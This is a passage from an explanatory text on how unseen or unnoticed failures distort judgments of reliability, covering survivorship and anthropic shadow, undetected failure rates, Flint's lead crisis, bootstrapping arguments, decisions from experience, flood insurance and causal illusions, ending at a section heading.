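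The claw couldn't collect large rocks, so their absence from the sample is no evidence about whether they contain plaxium. The camera would have found large rocks with plaxium if there were any. If half of all plaxium rocks were large, the chance that the first two finds would both be small is 1 in 4, and the chance that the first twelve would all be small is 1 in 4,096. People's answers followed this logic. The two groups hardly differed after two rocks, but after six and twelve, the camera group was clearly more doubtful that large rocks contained plaxium.

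Participants could also take into account how common large rocks were, but only with help. In an experiment with 789 people, a short statement that large rocks were rare did not lead the camera group to treat their absence as weaker evidence. The camera group did so in a follow-up that included a picture of small rocks outnumbering large ones by about 25 to 1.

These results look more hopeful than those of the investment experiments, but people seemed to overlook one kind of missing case. In another version, 100 students saw 20 small birds with plaxium in their blood, and half knew that only animals with plaxium had passed the screening. The screening would have removed any small birds without plaxium, so the sample could not show how many small birds had it. Hayes and colleagues compared the students with a statistical model that allowed for the birds that might have been screened out, and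 the students appeared less likely to consider them. The listener among the parents makes the same mistake when nearly everyone who speaks has healthy children, forgetting that most parents who did the same thing with a worse result stayed silent.

People who learn how a sample was selected only after seeing it may still be able to correct their conclusions. In *Changing your mind about the data* (2024), Hayes, Pham and colleagues showed people a sample, then replaced the original explanation of how it had been selected with a different one. People revised their conclusions to fit the new explanation. An earlier study by Ransom and colleagues found that explanations given after the data had little effect, possibly because the study used unfamiliar materials, such as rocks from an invented planet, instead of animals.

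### When a failure would have removed the observer

People sometimes defend an old habit by saying that they grew up without seat belts and are still here. Listeners hear this only from survivors, because anyone who died for lack of a seat belt can't reply. The speaker, unlike the listener, faced the risk and survived it, but could never have observed the other outcome, so it's not obvious whether they can learn anything from having survived.

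The same puzzle arises for humanity as a whole. Scientists estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, enormous volcanic eruptions and exploding stars partly from how often they have happened. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this method underestimates the risk of the worst events, because observers can exist only on a planet where such events left somebody alive. The term **anthropic shadow** refers to the part of history that nobody could have survived to observe.

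Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 50% chance of a catastrophe during some long period, and suppose that life comes through a catastrophe only 10% of the time. About 500 planets have no catastrophe. Another 500 have one, and 50 of those keep their inhabitants. Of the 550 planets with anyone left to study the past, only 50, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their history. In general, if c is the chance of a catastrophe and s is the chance of surviving one, the share of inhabited planets with a catastrophe in their past is

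cs / (1 − c + cs)

The true chance c is larger than this share by a factor of (1 − c + cs)/s, which is 5.5 in the example. The factor grows without limit as s approaches zero, so the deadliest events are the most underrepresented in the histories observers can read.

The arithmetic is correct, but the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that it does not bias estimates of these risks based on history. A story by the philosopher John Leslie shows why survival might count as evidence. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but still has an excellent reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, because survival was far more likely if they did.

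We can apply the same reasoning to the planets. Suppose the inhabitants of one planet do not know whether the chance of a catastrophe was 10% or 50%, think both equally likely, and find no catastrophe in their past. They have two pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Probability if the risk was 10% | Probability if the risk was 50% | Likelihood ratio, 50% against 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life on the planet survived | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
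| Its history has no catastrophe, given that life survived | 0.989 | 0.909 | 0.92 |
| Both together | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Someone who takes survival for granted uses only the second row, and lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 48%. Adding the first row lowers it to 36%, the same as if the inhabitants had watched the planet from a safe distance. The shadow makes the history less informative, but the inhabitants' survival is also evidence, and it makes up the difference. The 36% is also right on average. Out of 1,000 planets of each kind, 900 of the safer ones and 500 of the more dangerous ones would have no catastrophe, so 36% of the 1,400 planets without a catastrophe would be the more dangerous kind.

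*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival so far to estimate the maximum yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the probability of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower.

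The shadow argument might still hold if every planet faces the same unknown risk and there are so many planets that somebody will survive somewhere at either level of risk. The existence of survivors is then no evidence about the risk, but philosophers disagree about whether being a survivor is evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as though they had been picked at random from all the observers who exist. If each inhabited planet has equally many observers, 99% of observers would see no catastrophe at the lower risk and 91% at the higher one, so the answer is 48% and the shadow remains. The rival self-indication assumption gives extra weight to possibilities that contain more observers, which brings the answer back to 36%.

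On the critics' view, surviving a childhood without seat belts is real evidence that they are unnecessary, but it is weak because most children would have survived with or without them. It is about as weak as the evidence from one household that escaped cholera in 1854. For asteroids, scientists can partly avoid the dispute by counting craters on the Moon, which has been through much the same bombardment as the Earth. Those craters would be there whether or not anyone on Earth had survived.

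## Successes that nobody checked

When a system fails and nobody notices, people usually count that use as a success. They say "it worked" when they know only that they saw no failure.

### How unnoticed failures change the numbers

Suppose a system fails on a share f of its uses, and its user notices each failure with probability d. If the user never mistakes a success for a failure, then

apparent failure rate = f × d

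A system that fails 10% of the time seems to fail 5% of the time if the user notices half of the failures, and 0.1% of the time if the user notices one in a hundred. If the user notices none of them, the system seems perfect no matter how often it fails.

Counting failures as successes because nobody checked them can mislead people even more than missing reports do. A system that never works can have a perfect record if its failures are counted as successes, but it would have no successes to show if they were only left out.

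The rule of three then limits f × d instead of f. After n uses without a noticed failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/(n × d). For 1,000 uses, that gives:

| Chance of noticing a failure (d) | Highest failure rate that fits the record, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0.3% | about 100% |

In the last row, 1,000 apparent successes are barely enough to rule out a system that fails every time. Engineers face the same problem in testing. If the checker caught only half of the failures, the emergency shutdown system's 4,602 demands without a detected failure would support a claim of no more than 1 failure in 500 demands, not 1 in 1,000.

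A longer record can make up for a low chance of detecting each failure, since ten times as many uses compensate for a chance ten times lower, but no record is long enough if the chance is zero. The chance is often high for one kind of failure and zero for another. A homeowner who would spot any leak but could never detect dissolved lead learns nothing about lead from thirty years without a leak.

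### Lead in Flint's water

Lead in drinking water harms children even when they survive and look healthy. It mainly affects intelligence and behaviour, and parents have almost no chance of noticing this because they can't compare their child with the same child raised without lead.

In April 2014, Flint, a city of about 99,000 people in Michigan, stopped buying Lake Huron water from Detroit and began drawing on the Flint River to save money. The river water was more corrosive, many of the city's pipes contained lead, and the treatment plant did not use corrosion control. Residents soon complained about rashes and about the water's colour, taste and smell, but they could not tell from these signs how much lead their children were absorbing.

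Researchers at Hurley Medical Center, a hospital in Flint, compared blood tests of children under five from the same months of 2013 and 2015. The share with elevated blood lead (at least 5 micrograms per decilitre) rose from 2.4% of 736 children to 4.9% of 737. In the wards with the most lead in the water, it rose from 4.0% to 10.6%. Outside the city, where the water source had not changed, it rose from 0.7% to 1.2%, which could easily be chance.

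The citywide rise amounts to about 18 extra children out of more than 700. Even if elevated lead caused a visible symptom, a family that knew twenty other children would probably not have noticed the change. The county declared an emergency soon after the researchers announced their first results, and Flint returned to Detroit's water in October 2015.

Kennedy, Yard and colleagues (2016), in *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years*, found a similar rise in a separate analysis of 9,422 tests:

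| Period | Tests with elevated lead | Winter tests only |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the switch | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| River water, before a water advisory in January 2015 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| River water, after the advisory | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| After the return to Detroit's water | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The advisory was about disinfection by-products, but it probably also reduced children's exposure to lead because families switched to bottled water. The winter figures suggest that children's blood lead only returned to about its level before the crisis, though they rest on few cases. The improvement looks much larger in the last row, but 78% of the tests in that period took place in winter, when children's blood lead is usually lower.

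Blood tests miss cases too. About half of the lead leaves the blood within a month. Doctors usually test children at ages one and two, but babies who drink formula made with tap water are at greater risk. Cambri, Goldsworthy and colleagues (2024), in *Flint Tooth Fairy (Flint Assessment of In-Utero and At-Risk Young)*, call routine blood screening a poor indicator of exposure from water, and plan to measure the lead in shed baby teeth.

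The rise interrupted a long decline. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study Examines Blood Lead Levels of Flint Children*, the share of Flint's young children above the same threshold fell from 11.8% in 2006 to 3.2% in 2016. Elevated blood lead levels were therefore more common in 2006 than during the crisis, and they were no easier for parents to notice.

Health officials can test people before any harm is visible. After tests in 2020 and 2021 found lead in the drinking water of East Otago, New Zealand, officials offered every resident a blood test, as Roy, Jack and colleagues (2026) report in *Blood Lead Levels in Adults and Children of East Otago Communities*.

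### Failures that come later

Some failures are obvious but take years to happen. Suppose a new type of pipe joint always bursts exactly ten years after a plumber fits it. Plumbers fit 100 in the first year, and the number doubles every year after that. By the end of the twelfth year they have fitted 409,500, and only the 300 from the first two years have burst. The joint seems to have a failure rate of 0.07%, although every one of them will fail.

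The same formula applies if d is the share of eventual failures that have already happened. Faster sales growth makes the record look better, because more of the joints in use are new. A large number of users is therefore weak evidence about slow failures, and the age of the oldest uses matters more.

### The driver and the petrol gauge

Philosophers have studied the extreme case, in which the only check on a source of information is the source itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces the modern discussion to William Alston, who considered how somebody might show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is a **track-record argument**, in which somebody collects many beliefs formed by looking or listening, counts how many were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. But they have to look or listen again to find out whether those beliefs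 were true.

Anyone who accepts the argument's premises is already relying on perception. Alston called this **epistemic circularity**. It differs from ordinary circularity because the argument doesn't use its conclusion as a premise.

Jonathan Vogel gave the best-known example in 2000. A driver named Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge indicates, though she has no idea whether it is reliable. In fact it is. She reasons as follows:

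1. The tank is full. (She learns this from the gauge.)
2. The gauge reads "full". (She sees this.)
3. So the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full.
4. So the gauge was right this time.
5. She does the same on many other days, with different readings, and the gauge is "right" every time.
6. So the gauge is reliable.

Philosophers call this **bootstrapping**. Each step looks permissible under reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Her belief about the tank is justified because the gauge is reliable, and her belief about the reading is justified because her eyesight is reliable. Steps 3 and 4 are simple logic, and step 6 generalises from many cases, as people do all the time.

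Titelbaum shows in *Tell Me You Love Me* that the problem remains even without the generalisation. Suppose Roxanne somehow knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. She then needs only one reading to "prove" that it is always right.

Her conclusion is true but unjustified, because she would have reached it with a broken gauge too. If the gauge read "full" when the tank was half empty, she would have believed the tank was full and recorded another match. Her method cannot detect errors, so a run of matches of any length is equally likely whether or not the gauge works, which means its likelihood ratio is 1.

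A dipstick would make the matches informative. Suppose a broken gauge would point at random to one of five marks. A match between gauge and dipstick is five times as likely if the gauge works, and three matches in a row are 125 times as likely. If Roxanne started from even odds, three days of matches would make her more than 99% sure that the gauge works, while reading the gauge alone for thirty years would leave her at 50%.

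### Attempts to block or accept the argument

One reply is that Roxanne never knew the tank was full, because nobody can learn anything from a source without first knowing it is reliable. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that any theory without this requirement makes it too easy to know that a source is reliable, so the problem isn't limited to reliabilism. But the requirement leads to a regress. Roxanne needs a dipstick to check the gauge, her eyes to check the dipstick, and something else to check her eyes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, James Van Cleve argued that theories with this requirement seem to lead to scepticism about nearly everything.

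Other philosophers say she can trust the gauge's readings of the petrol level but cannot use them to conclude that the gauge is reliable. Titelbaum proposes banning what he calls **no-lose investigations**. In these, a person starts without good reason to believe a claim, knows that they will find no evidence against it, and knows that they will end up with good reason to believe it if it is true.

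In Titelbaum's example, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. He orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if the rumour is true, and to invent convincing ones if it is false. The jester talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. It would be absurd for the king to treat the stories as confirmation of the rumour, since he had arranged to hear such stories either way.

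Probability theory supports the ban. If H is the claim and E is a possible result, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The probability before the investigation is an average of the probabilities after each possible result, so if one result would raise it, another must lower it. Roxanne is certain to record a match, so recording one doesn't change her probability.

Jonathan Weisberg's restriction instead blocks a conclusion when the intermediate steps in the reasoning seem to support it better than the original evidence did. Roxanne's original evidence is a list of gauge readings, which doesn't show whether the gauge is reliable. She treats the readings as facts about the tank and then checks the gauge against them, so the conclusion seems to have support that the evidence never provided. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that a complete ban on such reasoning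 goes too far and that modest restrictions are enough.

This objection is partly right, because a source can sometimes expose its own faults. If the gauge jumped from empty to full while the car was parked, Roxanne would know it was faulty without using a dipstick. Alvin Goldman made a similar point about eyesight, which would produce many contradictory beliefs if it failed at random. Consistency is therefore evidence against erratic faults, but not against constant ones, such as a gauge always reading a little too high.

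A third group accepts some circularity. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that nobody can defend the reliability of memory without relying on memory. It also argues that if such reasoning were always illegitimate, nobody could give a good argument for the reliability of anything, even a car. Alston also thought a track-record argument could justify trust in perception, if perception is reliable. But he admitted that the same holds for crystal-ball gazing, and called the result "a stone instead of bread", because people want to know which sources deserve trust.

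Circular arguments may be sound but fail to persuade. Melchior (2024), in *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation*, explains that somebody who doubts the gauge is right to remain unpersuaded because they should also suspend judgement about how full the tank is, and so have no reason to accept the first step. This is correct, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with Roxanne's own reasoning, since she doesn't doubt the gauge. Philosophers still disagree about where her reasoning goes wrong. *Perfect‐Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning* (2025) attributes part of the fault to misusing the assumption that reasoners never forget what they knew.

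The ban on no-lose investigations seems the most useful of these answers in practice. People may have no choice but to trust their eyes and memory, but drivers don't have that excuse for trusting a gauge unchecked, because they can buy a dipstick and check it.

### Forecasts that nobody scores

Organisations reason like Roxanne when they act on forecasts and never compare them with what happened. Imagine a company that sets its production by a quarterly demand forecast. After ten years, the managers say that the forecasts have served them well. They have observed only that forecasts arrived, the company followed them and it is still in business. When a forecast was too high, the company sold the extra stock at a discount and blamed the sales team. When a forecast was too low, customers who found empty shelves went elsewhere, and the accounts did not record the lost sales.

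*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) argues that this could happen when organisations ask AI language models for help with strategy and policy. Errors are hard to detect in such complex problems, so trust grows without justification. As trust grows, the organisation has less incentive to supervise the advice and relies on it more. Pilditch does not measure how often this happens, but the arithmetic of f × d shows why it is plausible.

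Suppose 10% of a system's recommendations are seriously wrong and staff at first catch half of these errors, so they see a 5% failure rate. As their trust grows they check less, and eventually they catch only one error in twenty. The failure rate they see falls to 0.5%, so the system seems ten times better. Even if the true rate had doubled to 20%, they would see only 1%. The apparent improvement then gives them a reason to check even less.

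Scoring forecasts against outcomes can break this cycle quickly. Suppose a forecaster gives 40 unrelated events a 90% chance each, and 28 of them happen. If the probabilities were right, about 36 should have happened, and the chance of 28 or fewer would be less than 1 in 2,000. Looking up those 40 outcomes would give the company good evidence of overconfidence, which it would not get from even 4,000 forecasts it never checked.

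### What a check must be able to do

A check has to be able to come out badly. More precisely, it must be more likely to raise an alarm when the system has failed than when it has worked. If a is the chance of a false alarm, the likelihood ratio of a clean result, for failure against success, is

(1 − d) / (1 − a)

If a check catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successes, a clean result is about 0.11 times as likely after a failure as after a success, so a clean result makes failure much less likely. A check that flags failures and successes at the same rate is worthless, even if it often raises an alarm.

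The check's errors also need to have different causes from the system's. A second gauge connected to the same faulty sensor would agree with the first. The same applies to two checks used together. If each independently misses 10% of failures, together they miss only 1%, but if they miss the same failures, the second adds nothing. For a forecast, this means writing down in advance what would count as being wrong, and taking the outcome from records the forecaster did not produce.

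Finally, somebody needs a rough estimate of d, the share of failures that inspectors catch. One way to get it is to plant failures, for example by adding a known amount of lead to some of the water samples sent to a laboratory. If inspectors catch 12 of 20 planted failures, d is about 60%, and 6 real failures in the record suggest that about 10 occurred. If they catch none of the 20, d is probably below 14%, and a clean record from those inspectors is weak evidence that no failures occurred. The estimate holds only if the planted failures are about as hard to find as the real ones.

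## How people learn from experience when failures are rare

Even when someone notices and records every failure, people can misjudge how often failures happen. Their estimates depend heavily on how they get their information. A person can read that a product fails once in a hundred uses, or can use it and see what happens. Psychologists call a choice based on stated odds a **decision from description**, and one based on a person's own trials a **decision from experience**.

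Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes a seizure in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents and doctors can both look this figure up, but doctors have also vaccinated many children themselves and seen nothing happen. A doctor who has vaccinated 5,000 children has about a 70% chance of never having seen a seizure. The same risk therefore probably seems smaller to the doctor than to the parents.

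### The same odds, read or sampled

To test whether this matters, Hertwig and colleagues asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that gamble. They could press as often as they liked at no cost. When they felt ready, they chose one gamble to play for real money.

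One of the choices resembles deciding whether to pay for protection. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
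| 80% chance of losing 4 | Certain loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Certain win of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Certain win of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |

In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. In the second and third rows, the rare outcome is the 20% chance of losing nothing or winning nothing. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and only the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance.

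Later experiments found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was certain, and much smaller when both were risky. The 20-point figure is probably the better guide to decisions about safety, since these often mean accepting a known loss to avoid an uncertain one.

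### What a short experience leaves out

The students in the 2004 experiment pressed the buttons only about 15 times per problem, or about seven times for each gamble. Wulff and colleagues found a median of 20 presses in later experiments, and in 36% of cases people chose without having seen every possible outcome. They had usually missed the rare outcome.

Suppose 1,000 people each use a product 50 times, and it fails on 1% of uses. The probability that one person sees no failure is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The whole group would look roughly like this:

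| Failures seen in 50 uses | Number of people | Failure rate in their own experience |
|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 0% |
| One | 306 | 2% |
| Two or more | 89 | 4% or higher |

If these people estimate the failure rate from their own experience, their average estimate is correct, at 1%, but no individual estimate is. Most think the product never fails, and the rest think it fails at least twice as often as it does. They make these errors even though each person noticed and remembered everything that happened to them. If the group voted on whether the product needs a safety catch, most would vote without ever having experienced a failure.

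More experience helps less if people mainly consider recent events. Somebody who has used the product 500 times has seen five failures on average. If their opinion depends on only the last 20 uses, there is an 82% chance that those uses include no failures. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of what students saw predicted 75% of their choices, and the first half predicted only 59%. Wulff and colleagues found the same pattern across many experiments, but only when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling. It disappeared when the experimenter fixed the number of draws, so forgetting is probably not the explanation. People may instead stop soon after seeing something that makes up their mind, which would make the last few outcomes look unusually influential.

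An incomplete sample also makes a choice look easier than it is. A gamble that usually pays a little more but sometimes loses heavily looks clearly better to someone who hasn't seen the loss. People chose the option that had paid better on average in their own sample 66% of the time when they had seen every possible outcome, and 89% of the time when they had missed at least one.

### Whether people discount failures they have seen

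In *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that people appear to neglect rare events almost entirely because they haven't seen them. Prospect theory, the leading account of how people choose when they know the odds, holds that they give small probabilities too much weight. Fox and Hadar reanalyzed the 2004 data, replacing the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen. Prospect theory then fitted most choices, about as well as it fitted the choices of students who had read the odds.

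They also ran the experiment again with 46 students and asked them to estimate how often each outcome had come up. The estimates were very accurate, with a median correlation of 0.97 between what students had seen and what they reported. Fox and Hadar point out that if 100 people each sample a 2.5% chance of a prize eight times, about 82 of them will see only zeros. It is misleading to say that these people give the prize too little weight, because they don't know it exists.

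Sampling error explains much of the gap but probably not all of it. Several experimenters have reduced or removed this error, for example by requiring 100 draws or by arranging the draws to match the true odds. Wulff and colleagues found an average gap of 14.8 points in such studies. They also looked at cases from ordinary experiments in which people happened to see nearly the true frequencies, and a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data.

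However, forcing people to watch 100 draws may change how they pay attention, and the results varied from about 4 to 26 points. Attempts to measure directly how much weight people give to rare events they have experienced have also produced inconsistent results. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues collected, 12 found that people gave these events too little weight and 14 found that they gave them too much.

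In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020) tested four possible causes of the gap in one experiment: unrepresentative samples, dislike of unknown odds, the format of the information and imperfect memory. Only unrepresentative samples produced a significant gap on their own. A more detailed statistical model did not rule out a smaller gap from the other causes, but even people who learned by sampling generally gave rare events too much weight once they had seen them in the right proportion.

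If people overestimate a system's reliability mostly because they haven't seen its failures, showing them a larger record, such as the combined experience of thousands of users, should correct most of the error. A larger record won't be enough if they discount failures they have seen. The evidence favours the first explanation, though not decisively.

A failure's severity seems to only partly offset people's tendency to neglect rare failures. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people neglected a rare outcome less when it was also extreme, but they still chose as if it happened less often than it did.

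### Flood insurance after a flood

Homeowners in the United States can look up their flood risk on detailed official maps, and many towns have decades of flood records, so homeowners could decide from description. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tested whether they do, using data on every flood-insurance policy in the country. The federal government sets the price of this insurance, and a flood does not change it. If homeowners already knew their risk, one more flood should hardly affect how many buy insurance.

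In flooded communities, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its earlier level the year after. It then declined steadily, and after nine years it was indistinguishable from its level before the flood. The same rise and fall followed when another flood hit the same community. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), a study of Georgia over three decades, also found that floods raised purchases only temporarily.

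These are relative increases, so a town with 100 policies would have had about 109 at the peak. Most uninsured homeowners remained uninsured even after seeing a flood. Kunreuther, Botzen and colleagues report in *Insuring against catastrophic risks* that only 17% of homeowners in the area Hurricane Harvey devastated in 2017 had flood insurance.

A calculation shows why a short memory would produce this pattern. Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years and then has another. Someone who counts the whole record raises their estimate of the yearly risk from 10% to about 12%. Someone who counts only the last ten years, which included one flood, raises it from 10% to 20%. The second estimate will fall again once those floods are more than ten years old, even though the actual risk has not changed.

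The decline could also occur without anyone forgetting, because people who remember the flood may move away and newcomers may never have heard of it. Gallagher found that insurance fell back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers. But if newcomers who knew little about past floods were responsible, the jump after a flood should have been larger in counties where many people moved in, and it was not. The data cover whole communities, so they cannot show which households cancelled.

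Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in places that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded community. The increase was the same whether or not the two places had similar histories of flooding, so viewers seem to have reacted to news of the flood without considering what it implied for their own homes.

People do not always react this way to rare dangers. Gallagher (2014) contrasts the flood results with an earlier study of a cluster of cancer cases, where people's changing beliefs fitted Bayes' rule fairly well. All the cancer cases occurred within three years, while past floods are spread over decades. People may therefore be quite good at combining recent events but much worse at including old ones.

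### Changing one's mind when the odds are fixed

Homeowners who buy insurance after a flood might reasonably suspect that the risk has risen. Kunreuther and Pauly (2015), in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, designed an experiment to rule out that suspicion. They asked 1,346 adults in Florida to imagine owning a $100,000 house for ten rounds. Each round had a 1 in 25 chance of a hurricane that would do $50,000 of damage, and participants could buy full insurance against it. The instructions gave the odds, and participants were told at the start of each round that nothing had changed.

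Someone who accepts these terms has no reason to change their choice between rounds, yet 31% of participants switched at least once between buying insurance and going without. Another 60% always bought it, and 9% never did.

A third of the participants had a hurricane in round 2, a third had one in round 8, and the rest had none. Among people uninsured in round 8, 37% of those who had a hurricane bought insurance for the next round, compared with 22% of those who didn't. After round 2, the figures were 29% and 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. More than a fifth of uninsured people bought insurance after a round without a hurricane, so much of the switching was not a response to a loss.

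The reaction to a hurricane was, if anything, stronger in round 8 than in round 2. This is evidence against the idea that some participants doubted the stated odds and were learning from the hurricanes, because one hurricane in two rounds should worry a doubter far more than one in eight. Kunreuther and Pauly attribute the reaction to regret. After each round they asked people how they felt about their decision, and in round 8 those who felt worst were the most likely to buy insurance next. Once the analysis included this feeling, the loss itself no longer helped to predict who would switch.

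The experiment did not reproduce the opposite error of cancelling insurance because it has never been needed. Only 3.7% of insured participants dropped their cover after a calm round 8, about the same as after a hurricane. Kunreuther and Pauly note that in real life people often cancel after several quiet years. Ten rounds on a website, with a reminder of the odds each time, may be too few for people to start feeling that they are wasting money.

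Stating the odds over a longer period might help. A 1 in 100 chance of a flood each year is about a 1 in 4 chance of at least one flood in 30 years, and Kunreuther and colleagues suggest giving homeowners the second figure. Someone whose house has stayed dry for 30 years can then see that about three in four houses with the same risk would also have stayed dry.

### Remedies for problems that go away anyway

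People can also learn the wrong lesson from frequent successes. Somebody takes a herbal pill for every cold and always recovers, so they conclude that the pill works. Psychologists call this mistake a **causal illusion**.

*Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* describes the usual experiment. Volunteers read about a series of patients with an invented disease and learn whether each one took a certain drug and whether each one recovered. They then rate the drug's effectiveness, usually from 0 to 100. The experimenter has made recovery equally common with and without the drug, so the right answer is that the drug does nothing.

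The correct comparison, which *When Success Is Not Enough* sets out, is a subtraction:

ΔP = P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug)

If 80% of patients recover either way, ΔP is zero. But people often rate such a drug as effective, and they do so more when recovery is common, which psychologists call the **outcome-density effect**. According to the review *Illusions of causality*, they also do so more when 75% of patients take the drug than when 25% do, especially if recovery is common as well. Both effects make sense if people notice how often the drug and recovery occur together. Among 100 patients who are offered a useless drug, the expected numbers are:

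| Share who take the drug | Share who recover, with or without it | Patients who take it and recover |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 60 |
| 75% | 20% | 15 |
| 25% | 80% | 20 |
| 25% | 20% | 5 |

The drug is equally useless in every row, but there are twelve times as many apparent successes in the first as in the last.

When people choose how often to take a useless remedy, they can strengthen the illusion that it works. In *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014) let participants decide when to use an invented medicine that did nothing. Participants used it more often if they thought it had no side effects, and the more they used it, the more likely they were to believe it worked. A useless remedy can therefore gain a better reputation if it has no unpleasant side effects, because people have less reason to skip it and find out that they recover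 without it.

Some evidence of this comes from outside the laboratory. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* reports that belief in alternative medicine seems strongest for conditions that often clear up by themselves. But people may turn to such remedies for colds because conventional medicine has little to offer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Recovering from a cold after taking a remedy is weak evidence that the remedy works. Suppose 80% of colds clear up within a week untreated, and 90% would do so with a remedy that worked. A quick recovery is then only 1.125 times as likely if the remedy works as if it doesn't, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Ten quick recoveries in a row would raise the probability that it works from 50% to only about 76%.

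Safety products are even harder to judge this way, because most people who go without them come to no harm, just as most households supplied with contaminated water in 1854 escaped cholera. Suppose 2% of homes without an alarm are burgled each year, and a working alarm halves that rate. Someone who starts out 50% sure that their alarm works should be only about 53% sure after ten years without a burglary.

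A personal trial needs some occasions without the product. Someone testing a cold remedy could toss a coin at the start of each cold and take the remedy only on heads. But to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the success rate from 80% to 90%, they would need about 200 colds with the remedy and 200 without, which would take more than 130 years at three colds a year. If a remedy for frequent headaches raised the share that cleared up within an hour from 20% to 80%, about 13 treated and 13 untreated headaches would be enough. Personal trials are useful for detecting large effects on common problems, if the person can compare treated and untreated occasions fairly. People need evidence from many others to detect small effects or learn about rare failures.

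### Giving up after a bad start

Early failures can also make people too pessimistic. Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and never sits on one again, not even a cold one. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named the **hot-stove effect** after this cat in 2001. They showed that people who repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't tend to undervalue new options and options whose results vary a lot, even if they learn sensibly from each result.

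Suppose someone's old software works 80% of the time, and they try a new program that works 90% of the time. They switch back for good as soon as the new program's success rate in their own use falls below 80%. A single failure in the first four uses is enough to cause this, and the chance of at least one is 34%. About a third of people who try the better program would therefore abandon it within four uses, believing it is worse.

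Now suppose the new program works only 70% of the time. About 24% of people have four successes in a row and keep using it, but they will probably then see enough failures to change their minds. People who overrate an option tend to correct their error because they keep collecting evidence about it, while people who underrate it stop collecting evidence and can stay wrong for life.

A newcomer to a program hears opinions from two groups, and neither group's experience is typical of everyone who tried it. Most people who still use the program had good first experiences with it, and those who left remember it as worse than it is.

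The effect depends on people learning nothing about options they have given up. In some of the experiments that Wulff and colleagues describe, participants also see what the option they didn't choose would have paid, so they can keep learning about an option they dropped after an unlucky start. Outside the laboratory, people can do this by reading other users' results. Denrell and March also found that slower learning reduces the bias, for example when people wait for several failures before dropping a new option.

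How many failures people should accept before giving up on something depends on how much harm each one does. Going back to a restaurant after one poor meal risks only another poor meal, so most people probably give up on restaurants too soon. Someone who has a severe allergic reaction after taking a medicine is reasonable to stop taking it at once, even though they may never find out whether the medicine caused it.

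## Near misses counted as successes

A record that lists only successes and failures does not show when a use almost failed. If a driver falls asleep, drifts across an empty oncoming lane and wakes in time, the trip counts as another safe one. An event like this, which could well have ended in harm but by chance did not, is a **near miss**. Someone who knows only that the driver got home cannot tell this trip from an ordinary one. But people often count near misses as successes even when they know exactly what happened, partly because they judge decisions by their outcomes.

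### Judging a decision by its outcome

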